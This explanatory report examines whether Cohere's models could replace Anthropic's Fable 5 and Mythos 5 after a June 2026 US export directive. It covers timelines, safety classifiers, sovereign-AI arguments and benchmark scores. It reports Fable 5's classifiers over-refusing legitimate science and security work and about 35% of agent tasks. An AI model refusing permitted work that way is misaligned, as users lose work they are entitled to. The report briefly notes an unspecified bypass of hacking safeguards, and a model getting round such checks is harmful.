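# Whether Cohere's models could substitute for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

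## The June 2026 withdrawal and the models compared

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are large language models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026 and switched both off for every customer on 12 June, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In between, customers looked for other suppliers, and Cohere, a Toronto developer whose models customers can run on their own machines, offered itself as one. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, described a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses and many inquiries from governments outside the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*.

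Whether Cohere's models could replace Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the workload. A substitute is a model that can take over a given workload at a quality, cost and delay the customer accepts. A firm that summarises contracts might replace the model within a week of losing access, while a security team that looks for flaws in an operating system might find nothing comparable on the market. The displaced customers are the people and organisations that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 between 9 and 12 June, or had planned to, and lost access.

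### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It limited access to roughly 200 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. They received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and agencies that defend critical software. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners.

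Anthropic received the export control directive three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar American users, but they also lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

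The government acted because it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer could release a new model under such a standard.

The shutdown took a few hours. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model answered until shortly before 9:59 pm Eastern, when its replies were replaced by an error message with an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the same night that Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's other models were still available. Some early Glasswing organisations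 also kept Mythos Preview, since the directive covered only the two new models.

Mythos 5 returned first, but only for some organisations. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The letter, reproduced in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

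On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July and was due to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. Subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it through 7 July and had to use credits after that. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's remaining partners, some outside the United States.

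According to Anthropic's dates and Willison's log, customers had Fable 5 for a little over three days and then went without it for a little over eighteen days. Press accounts put the gap at either two or three weeks.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and intervene when a request looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

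That difference determined who could use each model. Anyone could use Fable 5 through a subscription, Anthropic's programming interface (API) or the large cloud companies. Only approved Glasswing customers could use Mythos 5, and they used it for defensive security work. Anthropic also planned a programme to give a small number of life scientists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones in place. The directive came before that programme opened.

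When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who call Fable 5 through the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the API returns a refusal identifying the classifier that caused it, and that developers can then have Anthropic's servers or software kit retry the request on another model, or write the retry themselves. A developer who does none of these gets no answer to the flagged request.

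Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8. On average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, but Anthropic said that most biology and chemistry requests would trigger one.

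How much users lost in the shutdown depended on their field and which model they had. A chemist with a Fable 5 subscription had already been getting most answers from Opus 4.8, which stayed online. The same was true of much security work on Fable 5. In those fields, the serious loss was to the Glasswing partners who had Mythos 5. Programmers, analysts and office workers, whose requests seldom triggered a classifier, lost a model that had performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 for them.

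Fable 5 was also slightly different when it became available again in July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. For some programmers who had waited for it, Fable 5 therefore passed more of their work to Opus 4.8.

### Cohere's models in June 2026

Cohere sells to businesses and governments, and much of its pitch is about where a model runs. Fable 5 runs only on servers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Cohere publishes its main language models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on suitable hardware. Running it on hardware the customer controls is called self-hosting.

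Cohere's most capable model in June was Command A+, released on 20 May. Cohere (2026) presented it as a model for "sovereign critical infrastructure", intended for searching company documents, writing database queries and analysing financial papers. Command A+ handles 48 languages, including every official language of the European Union.

Command A+ is Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas an ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, of which about 25 billion are active at a time (Cohere gave 24 billion in its announcement and 25 billion in its documentation). The computation per token is therefore close to that of a model a ninth of its size, but the hardware must still hold all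 218 billion parameters.

North Mini Code appeared on 9 June, the same day as Fable 5. It is much smaller, with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) describes it as the first of a new family of models, trained to work as agents on software engineering. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company's files. Its harness is the software that gives it those tools and runs it step by step. How much harness a model needs is one measure of its ability. Earlier Claude models struggled to play *Pokémon FireRed* even with a harness that supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone.

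The table sets the two Cohere models beside Fable 5. Mythos 5 has the same specifications as Fable 5.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Command A+ | North Mini Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 9 June 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Total parameters | undisclosed | 218 billion | 30 billion |
| Active parameters per token | undisclosed | 25 billion | 3 billion |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
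| Longest output | 128,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Weights | closed | open, Apache 2.0 licence | open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Intended use | demanding reasoning, long agent tasks | business agents, documents, many languages | coding agents |
| Where it runs | Anthropic's platform; Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Cohere's API and managed hosting; the customer's own hardware | Cohere's API and managed hosting; the customer's own hardware |

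*Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the launch, notes that Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size or architecture, so we cannot compare it with Cohere's models by parameter count. Among Cohere's own models, the parameter counts suggest that North Mini Code is a tool for a narrow job.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. By that measure, Fable 5 can consider about 2,500 pages at once and Command A+ about 320. Fable 5's longest possible answer would fill Command A+'s entire window. A customer who had been giving Fable 5 a whole archive or a large codebase would have to split the material up for Command A+ or add a search system to select what the model reads. Cohere says two of its older models, Command A and Command A Reasoning, accept 256,000 tokens, so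 a customer could double the window by using one of them instead.

Fable 5 and Command A+ both accept text and images and return text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data, nine months later than the April 2025 date Cohere gives for Command A+. The difference matters little when the customer supplies the documents, but it matters more when a programmer asks about a software library that changed in the autumn of 2025.

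The rest of Cohere's models did different work. Embed 4 turns text and images into lists of numbers that place similar passages close together, so that a computer can search by meaning. Rerank 4 sorts search results by relevance. Both support more than 100 languages, and Cohere's *Models Overview* lists both as proprietary, unlike Command A+. Transcribe converts speech to text in 14 languages, but Fable 5 did not take audio, so Transcribe did not replace anything Fable 5's customers had lost. Embed and Rerank cannot write answers, but they could help another model do Fable 5's work, chiefly by picking out the pages to fit into a smaller context window.

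North is a workplace product, not a language model, although it shares a name with North Mini Code. According to AgentWiki, it combines models, search and agents for tasks in human resources, finance, customer support and IT. For an office that had used Claude through Anthropic's own apps, North was Cohere's closest ready-made replacement for those apps. A company that had built its own software on Anthropic's API needed only a replacement model, either Command A+ or North Mini Code.

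Cohere has since added to this range, announcing newer search models (*Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter*), a translation model as large as Command A+, and a service that hosts other companies' open models. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 as a legacy model, superseded by Fable 5.1. None of these newer products was available to customers choosing a model in June.

### What the displaced customers lost

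Some customers had workloads already running on Fable 5 when their software began receiving errors on Friday evening. They needed a replacement that night or by Monday morning, so the speed of the switch mattered nearly as much as the quality of the new model. Few of them can have built much on the model, because it had been public for only three days; the exceptions were companies with early access and Glasswing partners who had moved over from Mythos Preview. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many of the companies with Mythos were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt cut those experiments short.

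Probably more customers lost a workload they had planned than one already running. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June and was preparing to admit others. Subscribers had expected to try Fable 5 at no extra cost for fourteen days, through 22 June, and the shutdown took away ten of them. Customers who had only planned a workload could wait, unlike those whose service had broken, and the wait turned out to be less than three weeks. But on 12 June Anthropic could say only that it was working to restore access "as soon as possible", and a customer with a July deadline could not plan around that.

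The restoration did least to rebuild confidence in future access. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", Axios reported. More than a hundred technology and security executives had already written to the administration that its action "created market uncertainty". Two days after the shutdown, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and said that countries would be at fault if they did not now "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

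A customer worried about the next directive has different needs from one whose code has just stopped working. The worried customer may accept a weaker model, or pay for a second supplier and hardly use it, as long as no one in Washington can switch it off. Pineau described her callers in similar terms, as businesses that wanted to diversify and governments concerned about their own access to the technology. Their interest is good evidence that confidence had suffered, but it is little help in judging whether Command A+ could do the work Fable 5 had been doing on the afternoon of 12 June.

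## Three answers to whether Cohere could fill the gap

Commentators on the shutdown gave three broad answers to whether Cohere could fill the gap. Cohere's leaders argued that customers should value control over a model more than its peak ability. Others saw Cohere as one of several suppliers that a careful customer should have in reserve. The third answer was that nothing then on sale matched the withdrawn models on the hardest work, and that Cohere was not close. Few people said exactly this, but it follows from combining what security specialists and early users wrote about the withdrawn models with the doubts others raised about Cohere.

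### Control before peak ability

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder and chief executive, attended the G7 summit in Evian, France, in the week after the order. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (2026), an essay that *Fortune* published on 17 June, he warned governments against "renting" AI, meaning paying to use a model that stays under its developer's control. He argued that customers who rent give up control of data privacy, security rules and basic access, and that a change in company policy or international politics can cut off vital systems at once. He compared the risk to a country's reliance on a single source of energy.

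What Gomez wants instead is sovereign AI: AI that a state or organisation can keep running without a foreign supplier's consent. He complained that many suppliers use the word "sovereignty" only as branding, and he proposed three tests of it:

- Control of the model. The customer can adapt the model to its own language, values and needs, and decides how and when it changes.
- Control of the data. The servers are inside the country, and no outside company can control or remotely enter the software or hardware. Storing data in a regional data centre is not enough.
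- Autonomy from suppliers. The customer can run the same system on different clouds or on its own machines, and can keep it running if an outside supplier's services shut down.

Fable 5 failed all three, because Anthropic decided when it changed and no customer could run it independently.

Cohere offers nearly the opposite. In Nolan (2026), *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, an interview from 23 June, Gomez explained that customers who host Cohere's models themselves can use machines with no internet connection, so the company has no remote access and cannot revoke the service. He had acknowledged one exception at Davos, before the shutdown, when he said that Cohere had "no external dependencies other than chips", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026). The exception is large because the United States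 has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and could restrict them elsewhere. Cohere also runs no data centres of its own and plans to use those of local companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Deutsche Telekom, so a customer's control of its data depends partly on those companies.

A model could pass all three tests and still write bad code, because none of them measures how well it does its job. Before the shutdown, Nick Frosst, another Cohere co-founder, argued that most business work does not need the strongest model. His motto is "not AGI but ROI", meaning that the company pursues a return on its customers' investment rather than artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person at most tasks. Cohere trains its models in simulated companies with invented emails and internal software, because its customers want help with filing expenses and summarising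 contracts and seldom ask for abstract mathematics. Frosst also argues that a model is only as useful as the data it can reach. Rules prevent banks and phone companies from sending much of their most useful data to an outside data centre, so a weaker model on their own premises may be more useful for work with that data than a stronger one that cannot access it.

Joelle Pineau put more weight on predictability. According to BetaKit, she told Bloomberg Tech on 15 June that businesses and governments wanted control over a predictable set of technologies and that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models had introduced volatility. The people calling her wanted to diversify both their models and the software that coordinates and governs them, and Cohere sells both. A customer who downloads a model's weights can test it once and then rely on it to stay the same, which matters to a company that has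 to show an auditor how a system behaves.

Frosst's own argument about access is more about countries than companies. If all of a customer's technology comes from one country, and that country sometimes shuts off access, "that's not a foundation you can build on", he said in an interview for BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* He recorded the interview before news of the shutdown broke. He does not think a country must make everything itself. In a talk to AI safety trainees in June, he compared sovereign AI to Canada's nuclear industry, which imports components but operates under Canadian oversight. *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026) reports that he also wanted the organisation that deploys a model to set its rules. A private firm might block hacking functions that a national security agency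 needs to test its own systems. Fable 5's users could not make that choice, because Anthropic set the classifiers.

Some large companies agreed about the off switch. Before the shutdown, Michel Richer, president of the AI business at the Canadian telecoms company Bell, told BetaKit that no one in another jurisdiction should be able to decide "what runs and what doesn't". ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* reported that after the shutdown, the French telecoms company Orange called for a European service "that will never be switched off on a whim". In the same report, Karine Brunet, chief operating officer of the consultancy Capgemini, said that sovereignty costs money and that companies have to weigh the cost against the risk they perceive.

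Everyone at Cohere who made this case had a product to sell. eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* reports that the company was preparing to raise money when Gomez spoke to the news agency AFP on 18 June. Cohere also sponsored the event where Frosst spoke to the trainees. Bell is both a customer and a commercial partner. Sovereignty had also been good for sales. Gomez said the US share of Cohere's revenue fell from about 80% last year to less than half by early 2026, while total revenue more than doubled.

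He tells customers to avoid any "single point of failure", but he wants democracies to "back champions and not spread our bets", since few countries can afford to develop a large model. A government could do both by funding a few developers and buying from more than one. But a government that funds Cohere and uses only its models would still have one supplier, even if Cohere could not switch off the models it had already delivered.

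### One supplier among several

Janakiram MSV, a technology writer, treated the shutdown as a purchasing problem. Manufacturers that depend on a part often approve a second supplier before they need one. In The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026), published on 18 June, he argued that models with open weights now give software teams the same protection. No single model wins at every job, so he matched candidates to jobs:

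| Job | MSV's candidate | Developer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on code that cannot leave the building | North Mini Code | Cohere | Produces more output tokens than rivals |
| Long changes across many files | Kimi K2.7-Code | Moonshot, China | Needs a lot of memory; only Moonshot had reported its gains |
| Cheap hosted work with a context window of 1 million tokens | GLM 5.2 | Zhipu, China | No benchmarks or open weights at launch |
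| Work that a cheap, familiar model can handle | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi, China | A reserve model, not a frontier one |
| Hosted frontier work in the United States | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed weights |

In MSV's table, Cohere gets one job in five because North Mini Code is small enough to run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and its licence lets companies use it freely. MSV suggested that a bank might run the model on its own machines for sensitive code and send bulk work to GLM 5.2. He left out Command A+ because the article is about coding, so his table doesn't show whether Cohere could take over Fable 5's work on contracts or financial papers.

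MSV thought teams could switch quickly. Coding harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code can work with models from several developers, so a team can keep its harness and use it with a different model. He was more cautious about quality, writing that open models still trailed on the longest agent tasks and that there was not yet evidence on whether any of them matched Fable 5 on the hardest ones.

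He wrongly wrote that Fable 5 was nine days old when the order came; it was three. He also wrote that GLM 5.2's weights had not yet been released, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had said two days earlier that anyone could download them. The New Stack discloses that its owner, Insight Partners, is an investor in Anthropic. That investment would give it a reason to play down the alternatives, but MSV recommended four.

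On 14 June, Mark Carney called for "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI that countries use for security and critical systems, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*. Redundancy means having a spare that can take over when the main system fails. A spare can be weaker than the main system and still be useful, so Carney's argument does not require Cohere to match Fable 5.

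Carney's government had an interest in Cohere's success, however. It had already agreed to work with the company on AI for the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). On 29 October 2026, Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere (Trinh, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, 2026). It is probably the largest stake the federal government has ever taken in a single private technology company, and policy specialists have questioned its size and whether governments should pick winners (BetaKit, *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, 2026). The investment reduces Canada's dependence on American developers but ties a good deal of public money to one Canadian company.

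Gordon (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, published on 16 June, quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who said that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He predicted that companies and governments would explore Mistral, Cohere and "capable Chinese open-source models" until Washington explained how it would judge frontier models. Triolo's firm sells advice on this sort of political risk, but he was not promoting any one supplier. His prediction was also modest, because customers who explore a model may decide that it does not meet their needs.

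### Nothing as good for the hardest work

The best evidence that Fable 5 was hard to replace came from early users. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, called it "a very real leap over every model I have used before". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that it could help him with things for which earlier models "were not worth bothering to query", including finding problems in a draft. Confluence (2026), a newsletter that quoted both men two days after the shutdown, noted that commentators like these had early access to the model. Both men were comparing it with the best models available, so if they were right, a customer who moved to any other supplier would have lost some capability.

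*Fable Flak*, an article in the Indian magazine Open, reports that people who used Fable 5 while it was available did not find it radically different in regular use. Reports of a leap may also be accurate, because someone who asks for a summary or a polite email will see little difference between two good models, while someone with a task that earlier models failed at will see a lot. The three days Fable 5 was available were also too short for most people to find out which tasks those were.

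Security specialists organised the best-known protest, the executives' letter of 14 June, in which they asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. By 16 June the letter had nearly 150 signatories, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", Bloomberg Government reported. That supports the view that security teams had lost something valuable.

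But the signatories also argued that models of this class were "quite good" and "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media, a security trade publication. Like Anthropic, they played down the bypass. They said GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese model Kimi could do similar code review. This helped their case against the order, since withdrawing a model achieves little if its rivals can do the same thing. It also weakens any claim that the withdrawn models were irreplaceable. The letter was about the US order, however, and is not evidence for or against Cohere's models.

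Stamos, who organised the letter, distinguished ordinary from exceptional work more clearly in Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and especially good at writing working attacks. A team could give it a program as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and let it search for hours. But he also thought models had already overtaken human bug finders in 2025, and that customers who wanted to find individual flaws had several to choose from. Stamos is chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security start-up, so he has a professional interest in access to strong models. Google, which employed some of the signatories, also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud.

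Some doubts about Cohere are about Canada as a whole. Carney said in September that Canada was among four countries at the "forefront" of AI. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) reports that Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser in the prime minister's office, disagreed. He put China and the United States "in a league of their own" and thought there was a good argument for placing Canada and France in the next tier. Private investment in AI in 2025 was US$286 billion in the United States and US$4.3 billion in Canada. Investment alone does not determine competitiveness, since Chinese developers have become competitive with American ones on a reported US$12.4 billion.

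The website OPM Wire criticised Cohere more directly, arguing that several smaller Chinese developers offered more capability for the money, and that a company could run their open models on its own hardware and keep its data in Canada. On this view, Cohere would be most useful adapting Chinese models for its customers, though it would then have no technology of its own to sell. In his *Fortune* essay, Gomez warned that autocracies were using subsidised, "state-influenced" models to spread their influence. The developer can't switch off a model that a customer has downloaded, but the customer still has to worry about how the developer trained it.

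Cohere's founders largely concede that its models are not the most capable. Frosst counts Canada among the few countries at the frontier, but says Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. The company has focused on smaller, custom models for businesses rather than the largest general ones, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*. French Tech Journal's *AI Pioneer Aidan Gomez Warns Democracies Are Losing the AI Race* reported that Gomez told the G7 leaders a democracy should rank second to the United States in the most powerful language models, and that none currently did, which would rule out Canada and Cohere.

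### The facts on which they part

Since Cohere does not claim to have the strongest model, the main disagreement is about how much work needs one. Frosst's case depends on the gap being small for contracts, expenses and searches of company files. Mollick, Mowshowitz and Stamos thought the gap between Anthropic's new models and the next best was large for the work they described. None of them compared Command A+ with Fable 5 on the same task, so the size of the gap has to be measured separately for each kind of work.

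They also differ on who can switch a model off. Gomez says nobody can once the customer holds the model and runs it on infrastructure it controls. If he is right, the same is true of Kimi K2.7-Code or any other model with downloadable weights. Cohere's advantage over those models would then have to come from its support, the languages its models handle, or its customers' greater trust in a Canadian supplier.

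MSV and Stamos disagreed about how quickly companies could switch models. MSV thought that a coding team could change models without rebuilding its software. Stamos said that most companies had no automatic way to move to a backup supplier, and that those that did had not adjusted their instructions for the second model or tested the switch. Checking whether a new model does the job properly can take far longer than connecting it, which may take minutes.

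The answer also depends on what else was available. Gomez compared owning a model with renting one from a supplier that might cut off access, and by that standard Cohere looks strong. But on the evening of 12 June, customers could still use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and within days they could also download new Chinese models. A customer who only needed to finish a project could choose any of these. One who feared another order from Washington would rule out the American models, and one who also distrusted Chinese developers would have far fewer options, of which Cohere and Mistral were the best known.

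## The overall capability gap on independent tests

The Intelligence Index, a common measure of the models on sale in June 2026, is a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on models from many developers. On the version in use on the day of the shutdown, Fable 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn, scored 64.9. Cohere's strongest model, Command A+, scored 37, about 28 points lower, and its North Mini Code scored 27.6.

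### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis converts a model's result on each test to a scale from 0 to 100 and adds up the weighted results. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 of the index dates from January 2026 and has four equally weighted categories. On 16 June, four days after the shutdown, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which gives more weight to agent work.

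| Category | Weight in 4.0 | Weight in 4.1 | Tests in 4.1, with their share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 25% | 34% | GDPval-AA v2, office work that ends in a finished file (20%); τ³-Bench Banking, customer service (14%) |
| Coding | 25% | 24% | Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks at a computer's command line (16%); SciCode, scientific programming (8%) |
| Scientific reasoning | 25% | 24% | Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions in many subjects (12%); GPQA, graduate-level science (6%); CritPt, physics problems (6%) |
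| General | 25% | 18% | AA-Omniscience, recalling facts (8%) and not making them up (4%); AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents (6%) |

Version 4.1 is also harder. The firm replaced the old office-work, command-line and customer-service tests with tougher ones. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the leading models all scored too high on it to be told apart. These changes probably hurt Command A+, because some of its best results were on tests that no longer counted after 16 June. Opper's *Command A+* reports that the model scored 74% on IFBench and 81% on the old customer-service test.

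### Scores on the two versions

The table lists the two versions separately because their scores cannot be compared. A dash means the model was not among the results that Artificial Analysis highlighted for that version.

| Model | Developer | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | Anthropic | 64.9 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 | 55 |
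| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | Moonshot | 54 | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open weights) | Xiaomi | 54 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | DeepSeek | 52 | 44 |
| MiniMax M3 (open weights) | MiniMax | – | 44 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 39.2 | 30 (probably this version) |
| Command A+ (open weights) | Cohere | 37 | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | 27.8 | – |
| North Mini Code (open weights) | Cohere | 27.6 | – |

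The version 4.0 scores for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 come from MEO Advisors, which reposted the firm's 7 June data. The scores for the Chinese models come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026). The second Mistral Medium score comes from the comparison page *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3*.

Every model in the table with two scores scored lower after 16 June, although the models themselves had not changed. The three American models lost about 5 points each, while the Chinese models lost between 8 and 12. Fable 5's lead over the best open-weight model therefore grew from 11 points to 16. If Command A+ also lost between 5 and 12 points, it would score between 25 and 32 on version 4.1, 28 to 35 points behind Fable 5. The larger loss is more likely, given how well Command A+ had done on the tests removed from the index.

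Command A+'s score of 37 beat those of some leading open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but the best open-weight models had scored 15 to 17 points more a month earlier. Cohere (2026) nevertheless presented the score as better than that of other leading open models. VentureBeat noted that Command A+ trailed its Chinese rivals on broad measures of intelligence. Even Qwen3.6 35B A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with less than a sixth of Command A+'s parameters, scored 43.5.

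Cohere's models compare better with Mistral's. Mistral Medium 3.5 was 2 points ahead of Command A+. Mistral Small 4, which has four times as many parameters as North Mini Code, was level with it. A customer who wanted neither an American nor a Chinese supplier had little reason to prefer one company over the other on overall ability.

Fable 5 led, but it was expensive. Artificial Analysis calculated that it cost an average of $3.25 per task in version 4.1, compared with $1.78 for Opus 4.8, $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone planning to use Fable 5 on thousands of simple documents might have wanted a cheaper model even without the shutdown.

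### What a gap of 28 points means

A composite gap is a weighted average of the gaps on the separate tests. A 28-point composite gap could therefore come from a 28-point gap on every test, or from no gap on half of the weight and a 56-point gap on the other half. The gap between Fable 5 and Command A+ varied by test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 answered 53% of questions correctly and Command A+ about 11%. The test has a weight of 12% in version 4.1 of the composite, so this 42-point difference adds about 5 points to the composite gap. But Command A+ made up answers less often than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested, according to the firm's *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026).

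A composite score can badly misrepresent a specialised model such as North Mini Code. Its composite score was 16 points lower than that of Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which has the same number of active parameters, but Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026) puts it only 2 points behind on coding. A programmer who chose between the two by composite score would have relied mostly on results for tasks other than coding.

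Artificial Analysis chose the tests to separate strong models from one another, and it removes a test once the leading models all pass. Much routine office work is easier than these tests, so a 28-point gap does not mean that Command A+ would fail at 28% of a customer's jobs. The index is also mainly in English, and the firm measures other languages separately, so Command A+ gets no credit for most of its 48 languages.

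The gap in test scores may understate the difference on long agent tasks, because a small difference in accuracy compounds over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Over 50 steps, the first model would finish about 61% of its tasks and the second about 22%. These numbers are invented, and real agents can often correct their mistakes.

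Command A+ was roughly thirteen months behind the frontier when Cohere released it, judging by a comparison with OpenAI's o3. That model scored 38.4 on version 4.0 and was among the strongest in the world when it came out in April 2025. Artificial Analysis also placed Command A+ in line with Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released seven months before Command A+, in October 2025. But Haiku is the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models, so Cohere was more than seven months behind Anthropic's best. Plenty of businesses were already using models like o3 for real work in 2025, and Command A+ could probably have done much of the same work, but not the tasks that became possible only with Fable 5.

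### Problems in testing Fable 5

Fable 5's score of 64.9 comes from a blend of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback when Fable 5's classifiers intervened, and the fallback answered on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Opus 4.8 scored only 3.5 points lower on the whole index, so the blending probably made little difference to the total. The blend is also close to what a Fable 5 subscriber received.

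*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how other evaluators handled the refusals. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th. Anthropic's later models have the same problem, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives scores with and without the fallback.

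Fable 5 did not lead every test. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks with checkable results, it refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed itself, while GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. With the fallback's work on the refused tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of all tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. On that evidence, a customer with this kind of work could have moved to GPT-5.5 without getting a lower pass rate.

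The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

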